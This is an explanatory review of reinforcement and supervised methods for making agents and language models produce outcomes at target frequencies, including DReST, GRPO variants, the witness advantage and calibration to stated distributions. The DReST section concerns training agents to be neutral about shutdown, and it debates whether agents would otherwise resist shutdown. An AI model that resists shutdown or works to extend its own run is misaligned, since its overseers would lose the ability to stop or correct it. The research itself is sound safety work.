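| A2C | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents chose at random even in gridworlds they had not seen, but on average their choices were well short of an even split. Their mean entropy of 0.747 bits could come from a 79/21 split in every gridworld. It could also come from an even split in three-quarters of them and a fixed choice in the rest, which would be worse for shutdown neutrality.

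The higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Ordinary agents were more useful on the training gridworlds, but their performance dropped more on new ones. With DReST, the drop was 49% smaller for PPO and 35% smaller for A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds, as other forms of randomness in training can do.

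A different explanation is that the two kinds of agent attempted different tasks. The ordinary agents always chose the same length in a given maze, and the usefulness score compares an agent only with the best run of its chosen length. If the ordinary agents mostly chose long runs, which have more steps and more chances to miss a coin, that alone could lower their scores. Comparing scores separately for short and long runs would show whether it did.

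DReST repeats each maze 32 times, so its agents see fewer different mazes in the same number of steps. They still overtook the ordinary agents in test usefulness within the first 10 million steps.

### Language models

The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data consist of 2,048 prompts from 40 task families. In one example, the model has to write a policy memo, which will be rated from 0 to 10, and picks one of four runs. Two last 40,000 timesteps and produce memos rated 7 and 6, and two last 60,000 timesteps and produce memos rated 10 and 8. An ideal DReST model picks the better run of each length with probability one half.

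The training algorithm was a version of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers in its group. The models saw each prompt once and gave 32 answers to it, for a total of about 65,500 answers. The test used 500 prompts in the same format from other families of tasks. The experimenters read the models' probabilities for the four options directly, so the results contain no sampling error.

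| Model | Training | Average probability of a long run | Length entropy (bits) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before DReST | 0.995 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | After DReST | 0.487 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DReST | 0.789 | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After DReST | 0.502 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The models came much closer to an even split than the gridworld agents did. Because their average entropy is almost 1 bit, they must have been close to 50/50 on nearly every prompt. A model that always chose the long run on half the prompts and the short run on the other half would have an average entropy of zero.

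The task was also much easier. The prompt stated every length and score, and the model only had to name an option. It never carried out a long task or discovered for itself that an action would extend its run. The results show that DReST can teach a model to choose evenly between two described options across new subjects, but not that the model would be equally balanced when the length of its run depends on hundreds of separate actions.

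An earlier version of the paper used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and prompts that described gridworlds with coins. Cullen and colleagues trained the model on 1,200 series of 32 runs with λ = 0.8. The coins in the test prompts were worth more than those in training, but it still had an average length entropy of 0.966 bits and perfect usefulness. On 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. A model trained with an ordinary reward chose the best long run every time.

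Of the two experiments, only this one compares how long it takes to train a language model with and without DReST. The DReST model became fairly useful almost as quickly as the model trained with an ordinary reward, but took much longer to reach a perfect score. The later experiment had no ordinary-reward model for comparison, so it can't show whether the larger models would have the same delay.

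### Thorstad's objection

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that these usefulness scores leave out a large loss in performance. In his example, pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. The ordinary agent collects 100 coins every time, and the DReST agent averages 50.5. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available at the length it chooses. If the long run offers 10,000 coins instead, the DReST agent averages about 5,000 fewer coins per run than the ordinary agent, and this gap grows without limit as the long run offers more coins.

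Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you are better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail. This is a bad argument because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can at each length and ignores its influence on the length.

The arithmetic is correct, but the loss is limited as a share of the total. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths and does its best at each collects at least half as much as the ordinary agent. With k lengths, it collects at least 1/k as much. This guarantee is weak if there are a hundred lengths and almost all the value is in the longest, because the agent then collects only about 1% as much.

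Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues had already drawn the distinction he relies on. They write that the total number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized this total would have to choose the longer run every time, which is the preference DReST is meant to remove. Both sides therefore agree that neutral agents give up some usefulness in the ordinary sense, but they disagree about whether it is worth it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for expecting catastrophic shutdown resistance need further assumptions and evidence, so designers may be giving up usefulness for protection they don't need.

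The loss could also be smaller in deployment than in the gridworlds. If the theory behind DReST is right, an agent that is unsure how long it will run treats the probabilities of the different lengths as fixed and does as well as it can at each, rather than choosing at random between stopping and continuing. It would still pass up some good opportunities, such as spending a minute to secure an extra hour of useful work. But its operators could extend the run themselves, and the agent would use the extra time well. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how much neutral agents achieve overall, which would show how large the loss is.

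### Uneven targets and other methods

Thornley and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues aim for equal frequencies in all their experiments. The two-run calculation suggests how to change the reward for an uneven target. Suppose the delivery robot should go left 70% of the time. Every trip earns 1, except that a second left trip in a row earns 0.9 and a second right trip in a row earns 0.767. If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected total over two trips is

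2 − 0.1p² − 0.233(1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 0.7. In general, the penalty for a repeat should be inversely proportional to the outcome's target probability. The designer could instead keep a single λ and pay more for left trips, but the right amount would then depend on λ and on the number of runs in a series.

Both research teams list comparisons with other methods as future work. One such method is a KL penalty toward a reference policy that already chooses at random. The earlier formula suggests that this would be more sensitive than DReST to errors in the reward. With β = 0.05 and a 50/50 reference policy, a reward of 1.1 for one route and 1 for the other gives an 88/12 split, compared with about 51/49 for DReST over 64 runs. But unlike DReST, a KL penalty doesn't require repeated runs of the same situation or a hidden history.

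Another candidate is constrained policy optimization, which maximizes reward while keeping some other average within a limit. It suits uneven targets because a designer could require, for example, long runs exactly 70% of the time. But if the limit applies only to the average over all situations, the agent can meet it by always taking the long run in 70% of situations and never in the rest.

The third is to maximize a weighted sum of usefulness and length entropy directly. Cullen and colleagues prefer DReST because calculating these scores exactly requires following every possible path through the environment, which is practical only in small gridworlds. DReST requires only a count of how often each length has occurred so far. A trainer who samples many runs at once can also estimate the length frequencies from that group, so the order of the runs no longer matters.

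## Rewards computed over a group of samples

A trainer can draw a group of samples from the same situation at once, count the outcomes, and base each sample's reward on the counts. GRPO already draws such groups.

### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to teach a language model mathematics. PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy when the policy is a language model, so GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same question. In the original experiment, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model scored them. GRPO subtracted the group's mean from each score, divided by the group's standard deviation, and used the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 kept the model close to a reference policy.

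Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so before the division each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With an ordinary reward, subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, because no answer affects the rewards of the others.

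### Why one score for the whole group fails

The obvious reward for matching a target distribution gives the model nothing to learn from. It scores how well the whole group matches the target, for example with the negative of the TV distance, and every sample gets the same score. Suppose the target is 30% heads and six of ten samples are heads. The TV distance is 0.3, so all ten samples get a reward of −0.3. Subtracting the group's mean reward, also −0.3, makes every advantage zero. In a short trial of this reward, Arabi and colleagues found that the training signal was zero at every step.

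A repaired version draws 256 samples for a prompt, splits them into four groups of 64, and compares the groups' scores. The signal is no longer zero, but it is crude because training reinforces every sample in an above-average group, including those with outcomes the group had too many of.

The repaired score can also favor dropping rare outcomes. Suppose the target gives one outcome 90% and splits the other 10% evenly among 64 rare ones. In groups of 64 draws, a policy that always gives the common outcome has a TV of exactly 0.1, while a perfect sampler averages 0.106 because so few draws can't reproduce so many small probabilities.

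### The witness advantage

The witness advantage gives each sample its own reward. Its derivation starts from the squared distance between the policy p and the target q:

D = Σ (p(x) − q(x))².

The slope of D with respect to p(x) is 2(p(x) − q(x)), so D falls fastest when each probability moves in proportion to q(x) − p(x). If every sample with outcome x earns a reward A(x), the average training update moves the policy in the direction that most increases Σ A(x) p(x), with A held fixed. Setting A(x) = 2(q(x) − p(x)) makes this the direction that decreases D fastest. At any moment the objective is still linear, like those in the first section, but the rewards change with the policy and are all zero at the target.

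The trainer doesn't know p(x), so it uses the *leave-one-out frequency*, the fraction of the other samples in the group that have the same outcome. The witness advantage of a sample with outcome x is

2(q(x) − leave-one-out frequency of x).

The name comes from the *witness function* of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which shows where two distributions differ most.

In the group of ten with six heads, each head has five heads among the other nine samples, so its advantage is 2(0.3 − 5/9) = −0.51. Each tail has three tails among the other nine, so its advantage is 2(0.7 − 3/9) = +0.73. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of −0.01, which leaves −0.50 and +0.75, so training correctly makes heads less likely.

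Arabi and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the size of the advantage reflects how far the group is from the target. With the division, a group with six heads in ten flips would give each head an advantage of −0.82 and each tail +1.22, whether the target was 30% heads or 50%.

### Bias from counting a sample and from subtracting the mean

If a sample were included in its own frequency count, it would always add one match. This match would cancel out because it is the same for every outcome, but the other samples would count for only (G − 1)/G as much, where G is the group size. The penalty for over-producing an outcome would then be slightly too weak, so the policy would produce the common outcome too often.

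Subtracting the group mean causes a similar bias. When a sample comes up heads, it lowers the rewards of the other heads in its group. This lowers the mean, so the sample's own reward is higher relative to it. The table shows where training would settle for a target of 30% heads, according to the formulas of Arabi and colleagues.

| Sample counts itself | Mean subtracted | Groups of 10 | Groups of 64 |
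|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| No | Yes | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 29.4% |

With groups of 64, subtracting the mean shifts the settling point by at most 0.016 in total variation distance. This shift can still matter for rare outcomes. When there are only two outcomes, the policy settles at zero probability for any outcome whose target is below about 0.8%, including heads for the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time.

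*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this bias for a wide class of group rewards. According to its formula, multiplying the leave-one-out frequency by (G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 63/62 for groups of 64, corrects the witness advantage. With two samples per group, no multiplier works because the frequencies cancel, and the policy moves toward always giving the target's most likely outcome.

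The bias is much larger for a similar reward, 2q(x) minus the leave-one-out frequency. Its average over the group equals −D plus a constant, so maximizing that average would minimize D. But each match between two samples lowers both of their rewards, and each sample's own reward includes only half of that loss. The witness advantage doubles the frequency to correct for this. Without the doubling, GRPO with groups of 64 would settle at 9% heads instead of 30%, and larger groups would raise this only to 10%.

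Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with two samples per question. With GRPO, the squared distance from the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49, as the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, lowered the distance to 0.08. Team-GRPO rewards each sample for the change it makes to the whole group's reward, including its effect on the other samples, and subtracts only a baseline that doesn't depend on that sample.

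The same problem affects bonuses for variety. If a reward adds a bonus for each pair of samples that differ, GRPO gives that bonus none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. A designer can compensate by raising the bonus, except in groups of two.

### Training results

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 target distributions, 16 from each of five families: biased coins, binomial (heads in a fixed number of flips), geometric (tries until the first success), Poisson (counts of random events, such as calls in an hour) and Zipf. In a Zipf distribution, a few outcomes are common and many are very rare, as with words in a language. Each of the 600 training steps used four prompts, with 64 samples per prompt. The run took about an hour on one graphics processor.

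On the 64 targets outside the Zipf family, median excess TV fell from 0.477 to 0.101. The table gives the medians by family, including those for the repaired group score and a sign-only version of the witness advantage.

| Family | Untrained | Group score | Sign only | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 0.361 | 0.440 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Geometric | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
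| Binomial | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.255 | 0.176 |
| Poisson | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.263 | 0.421 |
| Zipf | 0.563 | 0.447 | 0.523 | 0.024 |

The group score improved results on geometric and Zipf targets but worsened them on coin targets. Outside the Zipf family, the median TV was about 0.55 both before and after training.

The witness advantage left large errors on Poisson targets. On the four worst, the untrained model's draws averaged about a tenth of the correct mean, and the trained model's averaged about half. The draws were also far too spread out.

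For the coin with a target heads probability of 0.005, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target. The KL penalty toward the original model probably explains part of the gap. With the penalty weight of 0.02 used in training, the best compromise between the penalty and the target is a heads probability of 0.02 to 0.03.

Another model, trained with an entropy bonus and a reward for valid answers, tested whether variety alone would help. Its excess TV outside the Zipf family was 0.663, higher than the untrained model's. Many of these targets, like the 0.005 coin, require less randomness than the untrained model has.

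### The sign-only version

The sign-only version gives a sample +1 if its outcome is too rare among the other samples, −1 if it is too common, and 0 if the frequency is exactly right. Outside the Zipf family it did about as well as the full version, with a final median TV of 0.151 against 0.132. On Zipf targets it did much worse, with a median of 0.60 against 0.10.

The difference comes from outcomes that are too rare for the group to measure. Suppose an outcome has a target of 0.001. Its frequency among the other 63 samples is either zero, which is too low, or at least 1/63, which is too high. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appeared among them. The +1s and −1s balance at a probability of 0.011, where the outcome has an even chance of appearing among 63 samples. Training holds the outcome near that value, about ten times its target, and would hold it there even if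 the target were 0.0001.

The full witness advantage avoids this by using unequal amounts. A sample of the same outcome gets +0.002 if no other sample matches it and −0.030 if one does. Before GRPO subtracts the mean, these amounts average to zero when the outcome's probability is exactly 0.001.

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the sign-only version to protect privacy. The goal is to stop outsiders from estimating facts about a model's training data, such as the share of female patients, by counting how often a property appears in the model's answers. When the share of answers with the property in a group is below a chosen target, those answers earn 1 and the others 0. When the share is above the target, the rewards are reversed. Training stops once the share is within a set tolerance of the target. Arabi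 and colleagues point out that the targets were 50% and 5% and the groups had 500 or more samples, so neither outcome was too rare to measure.

### Comparison with supervised cross-entropy

Arabi and colleagues also trained the same model on the same targets with the supervised loss from the first section, cross-entropy against the stated probabilities. This fit the targets better, with an excess TV of 0.053 outside the Zipf family, compared with 0.101 for the witness advantage.

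But the supervised model got worse at other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 48.2%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 51.2% to 28.1%. The model trained with the witness advantage scored 58.3% and 52.8%.

This comparison is unfair to supervised training. The supervised run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high, and the experimenters did not tune it to preserve abilities. They mention earlier work by others that trained only a small set of added parameters for at most 50 steps and saw little damage. The KL penalty may also explain part of the witness advantage's worse fit, since it holds the model back from the target. A fair test would give both methods the same penalty. Training with the witness advantage can also reduce abilities, and a separate run on survey answers and draws from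 urns lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

The supervised loss requires the model's probability for the exact text of every outcome, while the witness advantage requires only samples and a program that recognizes their outcomes. The second requirement is easier to meet when an outcome has many wordings or comes at the end of a long task.

### Group-aware policy optimization

Group-aware policy optimization (GAPO) is an earlier method for the case where all valid answers should be equally likely. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, give a valid answer the reward

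1 − (f − 1/L),

where f is the answer's share of the valid samples in its group and L is the number of valid answers. An invalid answer earns −1. Suppose a security agent must pick one of four servers, and five of ten samples name the first one. Each of those five earns 0.75, while a server named only once earns 1.15.

GAPO includes each sample in the count used to compute its own reward, and it keeps GRPO's mean subtraction. For a uniform target, these choices weaken the correction but don't change where the policy settles, because all outcomes should be equally common. For an uneven target, they would change where it settles, as in the table above. The reward also treats all valid answers as equally good, which Anschel and colleagues list as a limitation.

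Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained to pick an item from lists of 4 to 12. The test used ten lists of eight items from new categories, with 100 calls per list. The trained models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split was below 0.1. It was above 0.3 for the same models before this training, and also for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On open-ended requests such as naming a city, the trained 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers in 500 calls, up from 24 before training. This count measures variety, since nobody specified how often each answer should come up.

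Effects on other abilities were mixed. On grade-school math problems, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer-format rules but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under looser ones, so the model may mostly have become less consistent in its formatting. On a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.6%. Each test had only about 200 questions.

### Inverse probability scaling

With inverse probability scaling, the designer sets the target through the rewards themselves. Sinha and colleagues start from the feedback described in the first section, where common outcomes receive more of the training signal because the policy samples them more often. They cancel this by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. In idealized training, the policy's score for outcome i, from which its probability is computed, then changes at the rate

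r(i) − p(i) · R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. This is zero when p(i) = r(i)/R, so each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to this distribution from any starting point, provided no reward is negative.

For a 70/30 split, the designer sets the rewards to 7 and 3. If the left and right roads earn 1 and the muddy footpath earns 0, the robot splits its trips evenly between the roads and avoids the footpath. Small errors in the rewards change the split only slightly. Rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 give a split of 50.3 to 49.7, whereas with an ordinary reward the robot would always take the first route.

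The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If an outcome appears n times among G samples, each of those samples has its reward multiplied by G/n, so the outcome's total reward is the same however often it appears. A floor on the estimated probability keeps the multiplier from becoming too large; for example, a floor of 0.1 caps it at 10.

Small groups can make this estimate misleading for rare outcomes. Suppose the rewards are 0.95 and 0.05 and each group has eight samples. In a group with seven common samples and one rare one, each common sample gets 0.95 × 8/7 = 1.09 and the rare one gets 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. The mean is 1.00, so training makes the common outcome more likely. Groups with more rare samples have the same effect, and a group with only common samples has no effect because all its rewards are equal. The rare outcome's probability therefore falls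 toward zero instead of settling at 5%. With two outcomes, this happens to any outcome whose target is below 1/G, where G is the group size.

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain GRPO and FlowRL on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that a trained 4-billion-parameter model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
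|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The method also found a larger number of useful molecules in a drug-design simulation. In one task with a budget of 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478 different molecules above the required score, while the standard method found one.

These tests count how many good answers a model can reach but don't measure how often it gives each one. A grid test did compare the final frequencies with the target. The method's distance from the target was about a ninth of GRPO's in two dimensions, but 71% of GRPO's in four. In the earlier grid with 35 paths to one outcome and 7 to the other, the method kept both outcomes about equally common.

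Larger groups did not reliably improve recovery. On the causal puzzles, recovery was 17.6% with groups of 4 and peaked at 43.9% with groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2. With the same floor, it was 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. A floor of 0.2 gives every outcome with a share below 20% the same multiplier, so it can preserve variety without making frequencies proportional to the rewards.

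### Differences from DReST

DReST also gives less reward for outcomes that have been too common, but it counts them over a series of runs, and the designer has to hide from the agent where it is in the series. Samples in a group are independent draws from the same policy and have no order for the agent to exploit. The designer still has to keep them separate, for example by preventing the agent from writing to a file that it can read in other samples.

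DReST multiplies the task reward, so a run that achieves nothing gets no reward, whatever its length. The witness advantage, by contrast, is a separate signal that does not depend on how well the run went. If the task has its own reward, the designer has to add the two and choose a weight. Suppose the target is an even split between two routes, but the left route earns 0.1 more task reward. Training settles at about 52.5% left if the witness advantage has a weight of 1, and at 75% left if it has a weight of 0.1.

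Inverse probability scaling uses simultaneous samples, like the witness advantage, but multiplies the task reward, like DReST. With rewards of 1.1 and 1, the policy also settles at choosing left about 52% of the time.

### Outcomes that can be counted

All these methods work only if outcomes repeat within a group. If a model writes 64 different stories, every leave-one-out frequency is zero, and the witness advantage doesn't show which kinds of story are too common. A designer can use a classifier to sort the stories into a few categories and set a target for the categories, as Huang and colleagues did with patients' gender. The frequencies will then be only as accurate as the classifier, and the stories within a category can still become alike.

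Small groups are less of a problem for the witness advantage than for the entropy bonus on outcomes. The average leave-one-out frequency equals the true probability at any group size, while the entropy of a small group is, on average, lower than the true entropy. An outcome missing from a group receives no reward there, but its probability can still rise when training lowers the probability of outcomes that were too common.

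Arabi and colleagues suggest extending the witness advantage to free text by replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity. The designer would describe the target with example texts, and a story would receive a lower reward if it resembled the other stories in its group more than it resembled the examples. They have not tested this yet.

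## Supervised calibration to a stated distribution

When a language model answers in a few tokens, supervised learning is the most direct way to set how often it gives each answer. Researchers call this goal *calibration*, but the word also has an older meaning in machine learning, which concerns confidence.

### Frequencies and confidence

A language model has calibrated confidence if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence. It has *frequency calibration* if it produces each outcome as often as it should. A model can have calibrated confidence without frequency calibration. Suppose someone asks for simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the model answers "heads, 70% confident" on every call. Its confidence matches the coin's probability of heads, but it produces heads 100% of the time.

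Training for calibrated confidence can reward a policy for always giving the likeliest answer and stating how likely it is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q². If an answer has probability c of being correct, the average reward is highest at q = c, where it equals c². Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance and another 30%. The best policy always gives the first answer with 70% confidence, for an average reward of 0.49. Mixing the two answers 70/30, with confidences of 70% and 30% respectively, averages only 0.37.

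On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, a model rewarded for calibration as well as correctness had an average gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). But a designer can't use this reward to produce a 70/30 split.

The squared penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Log loss is also one, but Damani and colleagues point out that it would fail in their reward. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence, and earn 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, even if the model honestly stated 60% confidence, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.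 Supervised calibration avoids this problem because it has no separate reward for correctness. It applies log loss to the probability with which the model gives each answer, rather than to a confidence that the model writes down.

### Why log loss is lowest at the target

Let t be the target distribution and p the model's. If the training examples follow the target, the average log loss is

−Σ t(x) log₂ p(x) = −Σ t(x) log₂ t(x) + Σ t(x) log₂(t(x)/p(x)) = H(t) + D(t‖p).

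The entropy H(t) does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence D(t‖p) is zero only when p equals t. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at the target. For a 70/30 target, the loss is 0.88 bits at 70/30, 1 bit at 50/50 and 1.10 bits at 90/10. The loss never reaches zero for this target, so a trainer should compare it with the target's entropy of 0.88 bits.

Single examples are enough to produce this balance, even though each one shows only one outcome. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If it goes left with probability p, an example of a left trip raises the score for left in proportion to 1 − p, and an example of a right trip lowers it in proportion to p. When 70% of the examples are left trips, the average push is

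0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p,

which is zero at p = 0.7. The push is also strong when the model almost never goes left. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to sample a left trip before training can reward it, but here the data supply the left trips.

The loss trains the model to match the distribution of answers in the examples. If the examples show only the most common answer to each question, the model with the lowest loss always gives that answer.

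### Lists of valid answers

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used this loss to teach language models to choose at random. They listed the valid answers to a request, such as the numbers from 1 to 10, and minimized the log loss of the complete answers, weighted by their target probabilities.

When one answer could be the start of another, as "7" is of "70", the answers need a token that marks where they end. Without one, the probability of "7" includes the probability of "70", so a model can't make "7" less likely than "70". Zhang and colleagues add an end token to each answer in such cases.

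They trained versions of Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the models picked a number from 1 to 10, the entropy of their choices was between 1.07 and 1.88 nats before training and between 2.28 and 2.30 afterward. The maximum, when every number is equally likely, is 2.30.

For baby names, the experimenters trained on a sample of 200 names from US birth records instead of a full list. After training, Llama-2 gave 490 different names in 1,000 calls, up from 129, and most of the trained models' answers were not among the 200 training names. Fully minimizing the log loss would not produce this result, because the model would then give only those 200 names. For tasks whose valid answers couldn't all be listed, the experimenters stopped training once the loss was within 20% of its minimum. If the 200 names were all different, the model could still put about 65% of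 its probability on other names at that point. Stopping early preserves variety, but the target does not determine how often each of the other names comes up.

Another experiment controlled how often a few features appeared in longer texts. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 wrote about women in 966 of 1,000 fictional biographies. The experimenters then trained it on 210 short lists of attributes, such as gender, birth year and birthplace, in roughly balanced proportions. Afterward, 487 biographies per 1,000 were about women, 478 about men and 34 about nonbinary people. The descriptions of their achievements stayed varied, even though the training lists included no achievements.

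The training changed only a small set of added parameters and had little effect on a general test of writing and reasoning.

### Soft and hard targets

Baldelli and colleagues extended this approach from mostly even choices to distributions of many shapes. They prompted each model for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 1,988 such prompts from 24 families of distributions, and kept 12 other families for testing. As in the earlier work, they left each model's original parameters fixed and trained a small added set. They compared two ways of presenting the target.

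*Soft targets* turn probabilities for whole answers into probabilities for the next token. Suppose the target gives "7" a probability of 0.5, "70" a probability of 0.2 and "71" a probability of 0.3, and each digit is one token. The model should always write "7" first. It should then stop with probability 0.5, write "0" with probability 0.2 and write "1" with probability 0.3. After a second digit, it should always stop.

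If the target also includes other first digits, the trainer has to rescale the probabilities at each step. Suppose "8" has a probability of 0.6, and "7", "70" and "71" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.12. The first token should be "8" 60% of the time and "7" 40% of the time. Dividing the last three probabilities by 0.4 gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the targets after "7" are the same as before. Multiplying the probabilities along each path recovers the original distribution. For "70", that is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08.

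For each training example, the program samples one answer from the target distribution and goes through it token by token. At each step, it computes KL(target ‖ model), the KL divergence between the target's and the model's next-token probabilities. The loss is zero at every step only if the model gives every complete answer its target probability, so the best model is the same as under Zhang and colleagues' loss.

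*Hard targets* use only the drawn answer. If the program draws "70", it trains the model to write "70" with the ordinary next-token loss. One draw contains much less information than the full set of probabilities, so the program repeats each prompt with fresh draws, 32 in the main experiment. That is too few to show a distribution precisely, since even 32 fair coin flips have an expected TV of 0.07 from 50/50, but the model can also learn from other prompts in the same family. Hard-target training took 1,988 steps, compared with 189 for soft targets, and a typical run on four GPUs took 18 minutes instead of 2.

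Most of these distributions have infinitely many possible values, so both methods train on an approximation. The program rounds values to five decimal places and keeps at most 1,001 of them for soft targets, or 16,384 for hard ones. For continuous distributions, it cuts off the lowest and highest 0.1% of the probability and adds it to the two end values. This has little effect on a bell curve, but it removes the extreme values of distributions that produce very large numbers fairly often. Going from five decimal places to six raised the peak memory for building the largest list from 2.4 to 24 gigabytes.

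### The two methods at equal training budgets

In the main experiment, hard targets had ten times as many training steps as soft targets, so Baldelli and colleagues also trained four models on soft targets for 2,016 steps. They measured the error with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target. Unlike TV, this distance is small when a sample is 3.01 and the target value is 3.02. The table shows the distance divided by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. Each figure is the median over the 24 training families, tested on parameter values that were not in the training prompts.

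| Model | Untrained | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.362 | 0.287 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.773 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.048 |

At equal budgets, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Every result for the longer soft-target run was within the 95% interval for hard targets, both here and on the held-out families, which the next section covers. But the intervals are wide enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hard-target interval runs from 0.07 to 0.16. The intervals also reflect only variation from the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

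Soft targets seem to learn token probabilities faster. After 189 steps, the KL divergence for the next token was already about as low as after 2,016. The experimenters did not try hard targets with fewer steps, so those might also need less training than they received. In practice, the choice between soft and hard targets depends mostly on whether the designer has a full list of probabilities or only a source of examples.

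### Costs in arithmetic and formatting

The clearest loss was in arithmetic. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, the average estimated score of the 12 models fell from 0.494 to 0.321 with soft targets and to 0.414 with hard targets. These scores require a particular answer format. When the final number counted wherever it appeared in the answer, the average fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and to 0.551 with hard targets, so part of the soft-target loss was in formatting.

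The models performed very differently, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of 100 problems that each of the four models solved under the looser scoring.

| Model | Untrained | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 48 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

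GPT-OSS-20B lost almost all its ability to solve these problems, while the two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters changed little. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with reasoning turned off, teaches models to give short answers without working through the problem. This would especially harm a model that relies on long reasoning. More training did not worsen the damage, and Qwen3-1.7B's score recovered in the longer soft-target run.

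Average scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense rose slightly, and most of the models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better. The training therefore didn't simply make every token more random.

Some models also became worse at following a format. The experimenters asked each model for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, and checked whether a program could read the results. Soft targets lowered the share of readable questions in seven of the 12 models, while hard targets lowered it in three and raised it in three. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share fell from 100% to 21% with soft targets and to 35% with hard ones. For Gemma-3-27B, it fell to 64% with soft targets but stayed at 100% with hard ones.

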